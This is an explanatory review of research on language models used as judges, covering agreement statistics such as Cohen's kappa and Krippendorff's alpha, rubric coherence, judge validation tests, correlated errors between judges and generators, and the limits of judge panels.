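A rubric can make a judge's overall verdict easier to interpret only if that verdict follows from the judge's scores on the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests to chatbots. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

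Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the overall verdict $o$ from the five criterion scores $f_1,\dots,f_5$:

$$o=\beta_0+\beta_1f_1+\dots+\beta_5f_5+\varepsilon.$$

The weights $\beta$ show how much each criterion counts toward the overall verdict, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second, more flexible formula also includes squares and products of the scores. The table gives the share of the variation in overall verdicts that remained unexplained.

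| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the criterion scores barely predict the overall verdict. The model may have been following the prompt, which told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's field. Correctness, for example, may reasonably matter more for a proof than for a poem. A formula with fixed weights would treat such adjustments as unexplained variation.

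Another of the study's findings makes that explanation less convincing. The rankings on different criteria were almost the same, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. If the scores for individual answers are that similar, changing the weights would hardly affect the total. The high correlations also suggest that the judges formed one general impression and used it to score all five criteria. An evaluator would learn little from such scores about whether an answer was safe but badly written.

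One remedy is to calculate the overall score from the criterion scores with a published formula instead of asking the judge for it. The overall score then necessarily follows the rubric, but it is still uninformative if the criterion scores all reflect the same impression. Asking about one criterion at a time might help separate them, though it requires more calls. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the generators stayed the same. Lukassen and colleagues also split the verdict into separate criteria for their typed decision models, but this made little difference to the average bias.

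Published rankings can conceal incoherent judgments. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo-style ratings and counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one. After the conversion, the grading criteria appeared to explain 99.8% of the variation in the ratings, even for judges whose original verdicts they had barely explained. Evaluators who publish the original verdicts alongside the ratings let readers check whether the judgments behind a ranking are coherent.

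## What agreement with human graders shows

Evaluators usually defend a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. They use that figure to support two premises of the argument for replacing human experts: that competent human verdicts are the right standard, and that the judge matches them about as well as people match one another. The strength of that support depends on how the evaluators calculate agreement and how much the people agree with one another.

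### Raw agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Two graders who never looked at the outputs would still agree sometimes, and they would agree often if both nearly always gave the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

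If a judge and a person each label 200 outputs as good or bad and agree on 170 (85%), kappa depends on how often they use each label.

| | Both say good | Both say bad | They disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls 50% good | 85 | 85 | 30 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 |
| Each calls 90% good | 165 | 5 | 30 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.03/0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

The bottom row shows the 20 outputs that the person called bad. The judge flagged only five of them, so anyone relying on it to find bad outputs would miss three-quarters, despite the 85% agreement.

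Both situations occur in practice. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that checks AI responses for violations of a rubric, is close to the balanced case. Its judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* is an extreme example of the skewed case. Three law students agreed 97% of the time on whether a legal analysis contained a required step, but their kappa was only 0.14 because almost every analysis contained every step. Three model judges matched the students' labels 96–98% of the time, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The sample had too few missing steps to show whether anyone could spot one, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the students were careless.

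For scores on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation. Spearman's version, for $n$ outputs without ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an output's rank in the two lists. If a judge swaps the top two of four answers and leaves the others in place, $\sum d^2=2$ and $\rho=0.8$. Like an ordinary correlation, it ignores the level of the scores, so a judge with a perfect correlation could choose the best answer but might not be able to decide which answers deserve a pass.

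Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits labels with a natural order. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the quadratic version, which penalizes a verdict two levels off four times as heavily as a verdict one level off.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues made the largest comparison of these measures, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 2,391 human comparisons of chatbot answers, with ties allowed; JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct labels; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. To keep conditions comparable, they switched off or limited the reasoning that some models do before answering, so those models might perform differently in normal use.

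| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a raw agreement of 85% but a kappa of only 0.48. Across all 21 judges, the gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 percentage points, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows that chance can't explain all of it:

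$$p_o-\kappa=\frac{p_e\,(1-p_o)}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0.48, which is 0.37 below the raw agreement of 0.85, requires a chance agreement of about 0.71. But Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, because its three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) are roughly balanced. At that level, a raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.78.

Ties probably explain the rest of the gap. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 and a chance level of a third would mean raw agreement of about 65% over all the comparisons, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for the original GPT-4 when they counted ties. Leaving out ties would then account for about 20 points of the gap, and correcting for chance for about 17.

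Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues say they raise it. In the worked example, chance agreement was 50% with balanced labels and 82% with skewed ones.

Their advice to report kappa is still good, but kappa can mislead too. RewardBench's original files always put the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A". This gives every judge a kappa of 0, however accurate it is, because its raw agreement equals its chance agreement. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

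Kappa also combines false passes and false fails in a single number. In the example based on Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, the lenient judge missed three-quarters of the invalid feedback and has a kappa of 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught over twice as much invalid feedback but would have a kappa of 0.22. An evaluator who needs to catch bad feedback should prefer Gemini, despite its slightly lower kappa. Publishing the two error rates alongside kappa would show this difference.

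The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama fell 15 places based on the published kappas. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average. But the lack of spread is still informative, because three successive OpenAI models became much better at recognising correct answers without becoming better at matching people's preferences. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench.

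Disagreement among the human graders is a likely reason. In 120 MT-Bench comparisons that Calderon and colleagues analysed, experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The best model judges already have kappas at about that level. They match people on MT-Bench about as well as people match one another, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish among good judges.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

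Reliability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees an item again, and validity is how well its verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. A program that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable but have no validity.

Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested come partway to this extreme. When they repeated each judgment three to five times, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts. But both strongly favoured one position. An unbiased judge shown each pair in both orders should choose each position half the time, but Qwen was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

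High repeatability isn't evidence of a bad judge either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most repeatable judges, at 0.977, and had one of the highest kappas on every benchmark. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.888, but came fifth on JudgeBench. An evaluator can use repeatability to decide whether one run per item is enough, but needs evidence from outside the judge to check whether the verdicts are right.

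Agreement among several judges has the same limitation. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out that four models could agree and all be wrong by a clinician's standard.

### A task with a clear rule

Model judges agree most closely with human graders when a rule settles most cases. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the responses by a fixed rule. They counted a response to an improper request as compliance if it gave meaningful help and as refusal if it didn't. For harmless requests, they decided whether the model had helped or wrongly refused.

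Three people applied the same rule to a sample of about 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with their majority on 90.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.86, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 91.5%, with a kappa of 0.87. Pairs of the three people agreed with each other on 90.5–93.2%, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.89.

These kappas are slightly inflated. They imply a chance agreement of about 36%, as one would expect if the calculation treated verdicts on harmless requests as separate labels. A judge can't confuse those labels with the others, because it receives a different prompt for harmless requests. With just two labels, "helped" and "refused", GPT-5.5's kappa would be about 0.81. The human kappas would fall similarly, so the comparison between the judge and people still holds.

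A judge can also agree with a majority more easily than with one person, because a majority makes fewer mistakes. If graders are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, two of them will agree on 82% of two-label items, but a fourth grader of the same skill will agree with the majority of three on 88%. A judge as good as one person would therefore seem better. A fairer comparison is between the judge's agreement with one person and two people's agreement with each other. In *SciIntBench*, kappas between a judge and a single person ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, which overlaps the range for two people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also reports both comparisons, and its judges' kappas with each of five experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

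The judges did much worse than their average on prompts that hinted at misconduct without asking for it directly, such as a question about how to write up an unfinished experiment so that it wouldn't weaken the paper's story. On responses to these prompts, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority 77.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%, with kappas of 0.55 and 0.53. The three human graders also found these responses hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.66 among them, but the models did worse even though being compared with a majority gave them an advantage. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to ask for a specific product, such as a finished table, GPT-5.5's agreement rose to 96.5%. It is probably easier to tell whether a model has produced a table than whether general writing advice amounts to help with misconduct.

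### A task that people grade differently

Graders in the human-rights study had to make much less clear-cut judgments. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted the rulings. Three senior law students compared 60 of its analyses, covering 22 cases, with the court's own reasoning. They scored how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole analysis was, on scales of 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also graded, following the same instructions.

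The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several graders and ordered scores.

| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three students | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Alpha among the three judges | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation of each judge with the students' average | 0.16–0.33 | 0.23–0.28 |

On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, but they agreed only weakly with the students' average. The study concludes that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, the judges weren't consistent with one another. On average, DeepSeek scored the analyses 0.44 points above the students, and Claude scored them 0.54 points below.

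The weak correlations are less damaging to the judges than they look, because noise in the students' scores also limits how high any correlation can go. If $r$ is the agreement between two individual graders, the reliability of an average over $n$ graders is

$$R_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r},$$

and no judge can be expected to correlate with that average above $\sqrt{R_n}$, unless it also reproduces the graders' individual quirks. Using the alpha of 0.09 as a rough value for $r$, three graders give $R_3=0.27/1.18\approx0.23$, so the ceiling is about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is therefore about 70% of the highest value that a perfect judge could reach, while Claude's 0.16 is a third of it. To raise the ceiling to 0.9, the study would have needed about 43 students to grade every analysis.

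This ceiling is approximate. Alpha falls when one grader is consistently stricter than another, but this needn't change the order of the averages, so the true ceiling may be higher. The study attributes the low alpha to scores bunched near the top of the scale and notes that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Bunching makes it less likely that the students were grading at random, but a sample in which most analyses score 4 or 5 can't show whether a judge recognises a poor one.

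The students and the model judges agreed more consistently on average scores. Both gave the highest average to analyses written with an expert's step-by-step instructions, the next highest to those based on the court's official guide, and the lowest to those written without guidance. Averaging over many analyses removes much of the noise, but two random rankings of three items would still match one time in six.

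*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another open-ended task. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what mathematics teachers meant in interviews. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked up the broad differences that people saw between the models, but its ratings often differed from theirs on individual excerpts, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, but not to replace human judgment. Even using them to eliminate weak models needs more evidence, since people rated only 12 interpretations from each model.

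### When several verdicts are defensible

People can disagree because some of them made mistakes or because more than one verdict was reasonable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), annotators read invented applications and the rules that applied to them, then recorded a decision and the clauses that determined it. They agreed on the decision in 80% of cases but on the exact set of clauses in only 15%. Some of the disagreement over clauses came from notation, such as writing "cl-4.2" or "cl-4(2)" for the same clause, and some arose because several sets of clauses supported the same decision. A judge that chose a third valid set would disagree with both annotators without being wrong.

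A majority vote can hide such cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a forced choice, where each grader picks one label, and a response set, where graders pick every label they consider reasonable. The invented example below shows why the distinction matters. It assumes that people who consider both labels reasonable pick each one half the time when forced to choose.

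| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Pick "toxic" if forced | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Comment 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The two comments get identical forced choices, but a website that removes any comment at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would remove only the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't work out the underlying response sets from forced choices unless the options cover every possible set, for example by including "both are reasonable".

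This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a judge rates the same labels as reasonable that people do, but picks "toxic" in borderline cases where people pick "not toxic". It will seem inaccurate, and a judge that interprets the comments less well but resolves borderline cases the way people do may seem better.

Guerdan and colleagues studied the effect using five judges and online comments that people had labelled by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority labels best. But when the researchers assumed that 30% of the people who had picked "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude agreed with people on whether to remove a comment in 55% of cases, and Mistral Small agreed in 84%. Choosing a judge by majority labels would therefore have given a result 34% worse than the best available.

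Nobody measured that 30%, and the result depends heavily on it. If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small's decisions match people's in only 6% of cases and Claude's in 61%. If 40% would have, Mistral Small's decisions match in every case. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can depend on what people meant by their labels, but it doesn't show which judge is better.

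Evaluators can address this by asking graders which labels they would accept, or by adding an option for unclear cases. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges chosen using one rating per item and a complete set of options were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item and an incomplete set. Evaluators can also compare the distribution of the judge's verdicts with that of the graders, which keeps information that a majority vote discards.

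Evaluators also have to define what counts as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. The 83% figure may be the better measure if every expert's answer is acceptable, but it gives the judge credit for repeating mistakes if the few experts it agreed with were wrong.

### Comparing the model with one member of the group

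To test whether a model could take a grader's place, *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates automatically written literature surveys, replaced one expert on a panel with a model judge. The panel's kappa fell from 0.658 to 0.640, compared with 0.246 when random verdicts replaced the expert. The drop was small partly because the remaining experts still agreed with one another as much as before. Comparing pairs directly shows a larger gap, with an average kappa of 0.65 between the model and an expert and 0.70 between two experts.

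The five-step alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues checks whether the model represents a group of human graders better than a member of that group does.

1. At least three people grade the same sample, typically 50 to 100 items, and the model grades it too.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each item, the evaluator calculates how well the model agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person left out agrees with them.
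3. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the money and effort that the model saves.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and adjusts for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

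For example, suppose two graders call an answer good, a third calls it bad, and the model calls it good. If the third grader is left out, the model matches both remaining graders and the third grader matches neither, so the model does better. If one of the first two is left out, that person and the model each match one of the two remaining graders, so they tie.

The allowance has a large effect on the result. Suppose the model does better than a person on 10 of 100 items, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 72. Then $\rho^f=0.82$ for the model and $\rho^h=0.90$ for the person. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the test statistic is about −2.3 and the model wins, before adjusting for multiple tests. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about −0.4 and the model doesn't win. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the model would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace untrained online workers,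 because experts cost more. The model can therefore score further below an expert and still pass, which is hard to justify where mistakes are serious. For such uses, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to win against more than half of the people.

They applied the test to six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Passing didn't require high accuracy. On a task with 16 labels for the relationship between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time, but it passed because people agreed with one another only 33% of the time. It failed on MT-Bench, even though it matched the majority 68% of the time.

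That failure is weak evidence against GPT-4o. Its average $\rho^f$ was slightly higher on MT-Bench (0.77) than on the word task (0.73), and the allowance on MT-Bench was more generous. But only about two people had graded each MT-Bench comparison, so excluding one usually left a single verdict to compare with. Calderon and colleagues explain that disagreement among the remaining graders makes it harder for a model to pass, so a failure can result from unclear instructions or too few graders as well as from a poor judge.

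The result is also coarse with three graders, the smallest number the test allows. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used three graduate students and 120 questions to justify a judge that checked answers against a known correct answer. The judge won against two of the three students, a winning rate of 0.67. The only other possible rates were 0, 0.33 and 1, so a different result for one student could have lowered the rate to 0.33 and made the judge fail the test.

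The test scores a judge against the group's verdicts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a judge that always gives the majority verdict achieves the highest possible score. A judge that correctly disagreed with a mistaken majority would therefore score lower than one that repeated the mistake. Where a calculation, an experiment or a later event can settle the question, evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the judge's verdicts with that result.

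## Errors that the judge shares with the model it judges

Evaluators usually test a judge on outputs from a few generators and then use it to score outputs from others. Replacing human graders in this way assumes that the new outputs resemble the tested ones. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that this assumption can fail even within one task. It applied the alternative annotator test to GPT-5.4-mini, with one expert's grades as the reference. The model's winning rate was 0.60 on solutions written by people, above the 0.50 it needed to pass, but 0.00 on solutions written by language models. An evaluator who had tested this judge only on human work would have wrongly approved it for grading model outputs.

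*BenGER* doesn't isolate the cause of the drop. One possible cause is that a judge and a generator of the same kind make the same mistakes, while answers written by people don't necessarily contain them.

### Random error, bias and shared error

Averaging removes most random error, and an evaluator who has measured a bias such as leniency can correct the average score for it. A shared error, a mistake that two models make on the same item, is harder to remove. If a generator and a judge have both learned the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the generator will recommend the drug and the judge will approve the recommendation. Running the judge again won't help, and a correction measured on one generator may not work for another, because the overlap with the judge's errors differs between generators.

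In an invented example, a judge answers four-option questions itself and marks a generator's answer as correct if the two answers match. The judge is right 80% of the time and the generator 70%. Their errors are independent in the first column and overlap in the second.

| Share of all questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Both give the same wrong answer (false pass) | 2% | 9% |
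| Only the judge is wrong (false fail) | 14% | 5% |
| Generator's measured accuracy | 58% | 74% |

A judge that shares the generator's errors passes 30% of the generator's wrong answers, compared with 7% for a judge that does not. Its verdicts are still right slightly more often overall (86% compared with 84%) because it also rejects fewer good answers. Measuring overall agreement with people would therefore not reveal the shared errors.

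### How often models make the same mistakes

The second column assumes that two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. That figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

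Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Many models will choose the same wrong option if it is plausible, and if the answer key is mistaken, every model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong in the same way.

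Shared training data is a plausible explanation for the rest, since developers train on much of the same text and refine their models in similar ways. Nobody has established how much each factor contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a typed decision model, a different kind of judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid top marks among the possible causes, but its data can't separate them. Reaction predictors can also have gaps similar to those of the generators they check, as when one accepted an oxidant that a generator had apparently invented.

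### What a panel of judges adds

Several judges should be better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896.$$

Suppose a panel of three judge models decides by majority vote, and each model is right on 80% of questions. If the three always err together, the panel is also right on 80%. If they give the same verdict on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the panel's accuracy rises to 84.8%.

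A panel can even be less accurate than its individual members. Suppose all three judges are right on 70% of questions and exactly two are wrong on the other 30%, with each pair wrong together on 10%. Each judge is then right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Researchers often summarise the overlap by the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two judges, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. A panel of $n$ judges then has an effective size of

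$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate varies by chance, so it can't be used to predict the accuracy of their majority vote. In the example where the majority is right 70% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.375 and the effective size is 1.7, but a single judge would be more accurate than the panel.

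Repeated votes from one model are the least independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured the correlation between such votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

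Those three scores are weak evidence of how much correlation lowers accuracy, because the model is right less than half the time, and even five independent votes would have lowered its score to about 43%. The audit's predictions for all the repeated-vote panels are better evidence. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, and allowing for correlation reduced this to 0.8 points. Panels of different models also scored lower than independent judges would have.

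In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges had an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time and independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel may still be safer for an evaluator who has none.

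Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated of any pair, at 0.60.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. This comparison favours people because the same group of annotators supplied both the panel's votes and the reference answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

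Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
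| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

According to the paper's introduction, the mixed panel had the highest accuracy, but on RewardBench the three frontier judges did better. The mixed panel did come first on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons, with 71.3% accuracy. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 68.0% of the time on that dataset, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Adding weaker judges increases the panel's effective size because they make different mistakes, but it also adds judges who are wrong more often.

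Wrong reference labels could account for much of the correlation between frontier judges' errors on RewardBench. If two judges each appear to be 92% accurate and half of their apparent errors are due to wrong labels, those apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.48 even when the judges' real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose many real errors would make the effect hard to detect.

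When an evaluator uses a panel to decide whether one generator is better than another, the judges' errors can overlap, so ten votes on one pair of answers are not ten independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote was counted separately but not when each pair was counted once.

### Panels in medicine

The results are more encouraging for some clinical tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise unsafe replies to people with psychosis. Four chatbots answered 16 messages based on published case descriptions. Two people and three model judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help.

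Cohen's kappa between the two people was 0.80, and they then settled their differences to produce a consensus. Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. The panel therefore protected the evaluators from choosing a weak judge, although it was no better than the best single judge.

Reese and colleagues also cite work by Bedi and colleagues in which a panel of three models agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other across a wide range of medical tasks. A panel can do this and still share errors with the generator, particularly if clinicians often disagree. The psychosis study reduced this risk by using judges that had not written any of the replies, and by having psychologists and psychiatrists help turn the medical question into specific ones that a judge could mostly answer from the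 text. A judge that had to decide for itself what counts as good care would have more chances to repeat a chatbot's mistake.

### A ceiling on what the judge can measure

An objection from search research also centers on shared errors. To evaluate a search engine, assessors label which documents are relevant to a query, and a program compares the engine's ranking with their labels. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that using a language model as the assessor limits the performance that can be measured to that model's own. A ranking gets a perfect score only if it puts the documents that the model considers relevant above all the others. An engine therefore scores lower for ranking a relevant document highly if the model wrongly judged that document irrelevant.

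Human relevance judgments also limit how good a search engine can appear, but Soboroff accepts that limit because search engines are meant to understand documents as well as people do. When a model makes the judgments, search engines are measured against that model, and one that is better than the model will appear worse than a copy of it. Soboroff adds that anyone who trusted the model's relevance judgments could use the model as the search engine.

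The harm done by the ceiling depends on the errors that the judge and the engine share. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 documents, and an engine's score is the share of documents on which it agrees with the judge.

| Engine | Truly right | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 90 |
| Weaker, errors independent of the judge's | 85 | about 78 |
| Weaker, makes all ten of the judge's errors and five more | 85 | 95 |

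The perfect engine loses ten points. It still scores above the weaker engine whose errors are independent of the judge's, but below the engine that repeats the judge's mistakes. A ceiling therefore always lowers the scores of good systems, but they rank below weaker systems only if those systems share enough of the judge's errors.

Kim and colleagues found the pattern that Soboroff's argument predicts when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges greatly overrated models from their own company.

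The overlap in errors is greatest when the system being judged contains the judge. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took entries from a 2024 search competition and reordered their results with Umbrela, a language model that judges relevance. This improved the results, according to human assessors. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 when humans judged them. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two reordered entries was better in 18% of cases, more than twice the rate for the original entries.

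Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack, such as human relevance marks for the same queries. Dorner and colleagues have proved that without such an advantage, a judge no more capable than the generator is also limited in how much it can reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Whether judging is easier than solving

The main reply to Soboroff is that a judge may recognise a good answer that it couldn't have produced. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Kim and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, because their judges answered the questions themselves without seeing the answers they were grading.

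In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models solve difficult questions with how well they judge answers to them. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. GPT-4o and other models then had to pick the right answer from a pair, shown in both orders, and also tried to solve the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage correct for solving, then for judging.

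| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in coding, so neither is easier on every task. The percentages for judging and solving aren't strictly comparable, because a judge that guessed at random would choose correctly in both orders of the two answers a quarter of the time, while a solver can rarely guess a working program.

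Tan and colleagues also produced a set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. Claude's pairs were harder for both judges, but Claude had particular difficulty recognising its own mistakes.

These models are now old. Norman and colleagues' best judge reached 96% on JudgeBench in 2026, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists a score of 93.5% for the open-weight model Kimi-K3 in one of two conditions. Current models can probably solve most of the questions themselves, so their high scores don't show that they can grade answers to questions they can't solve.

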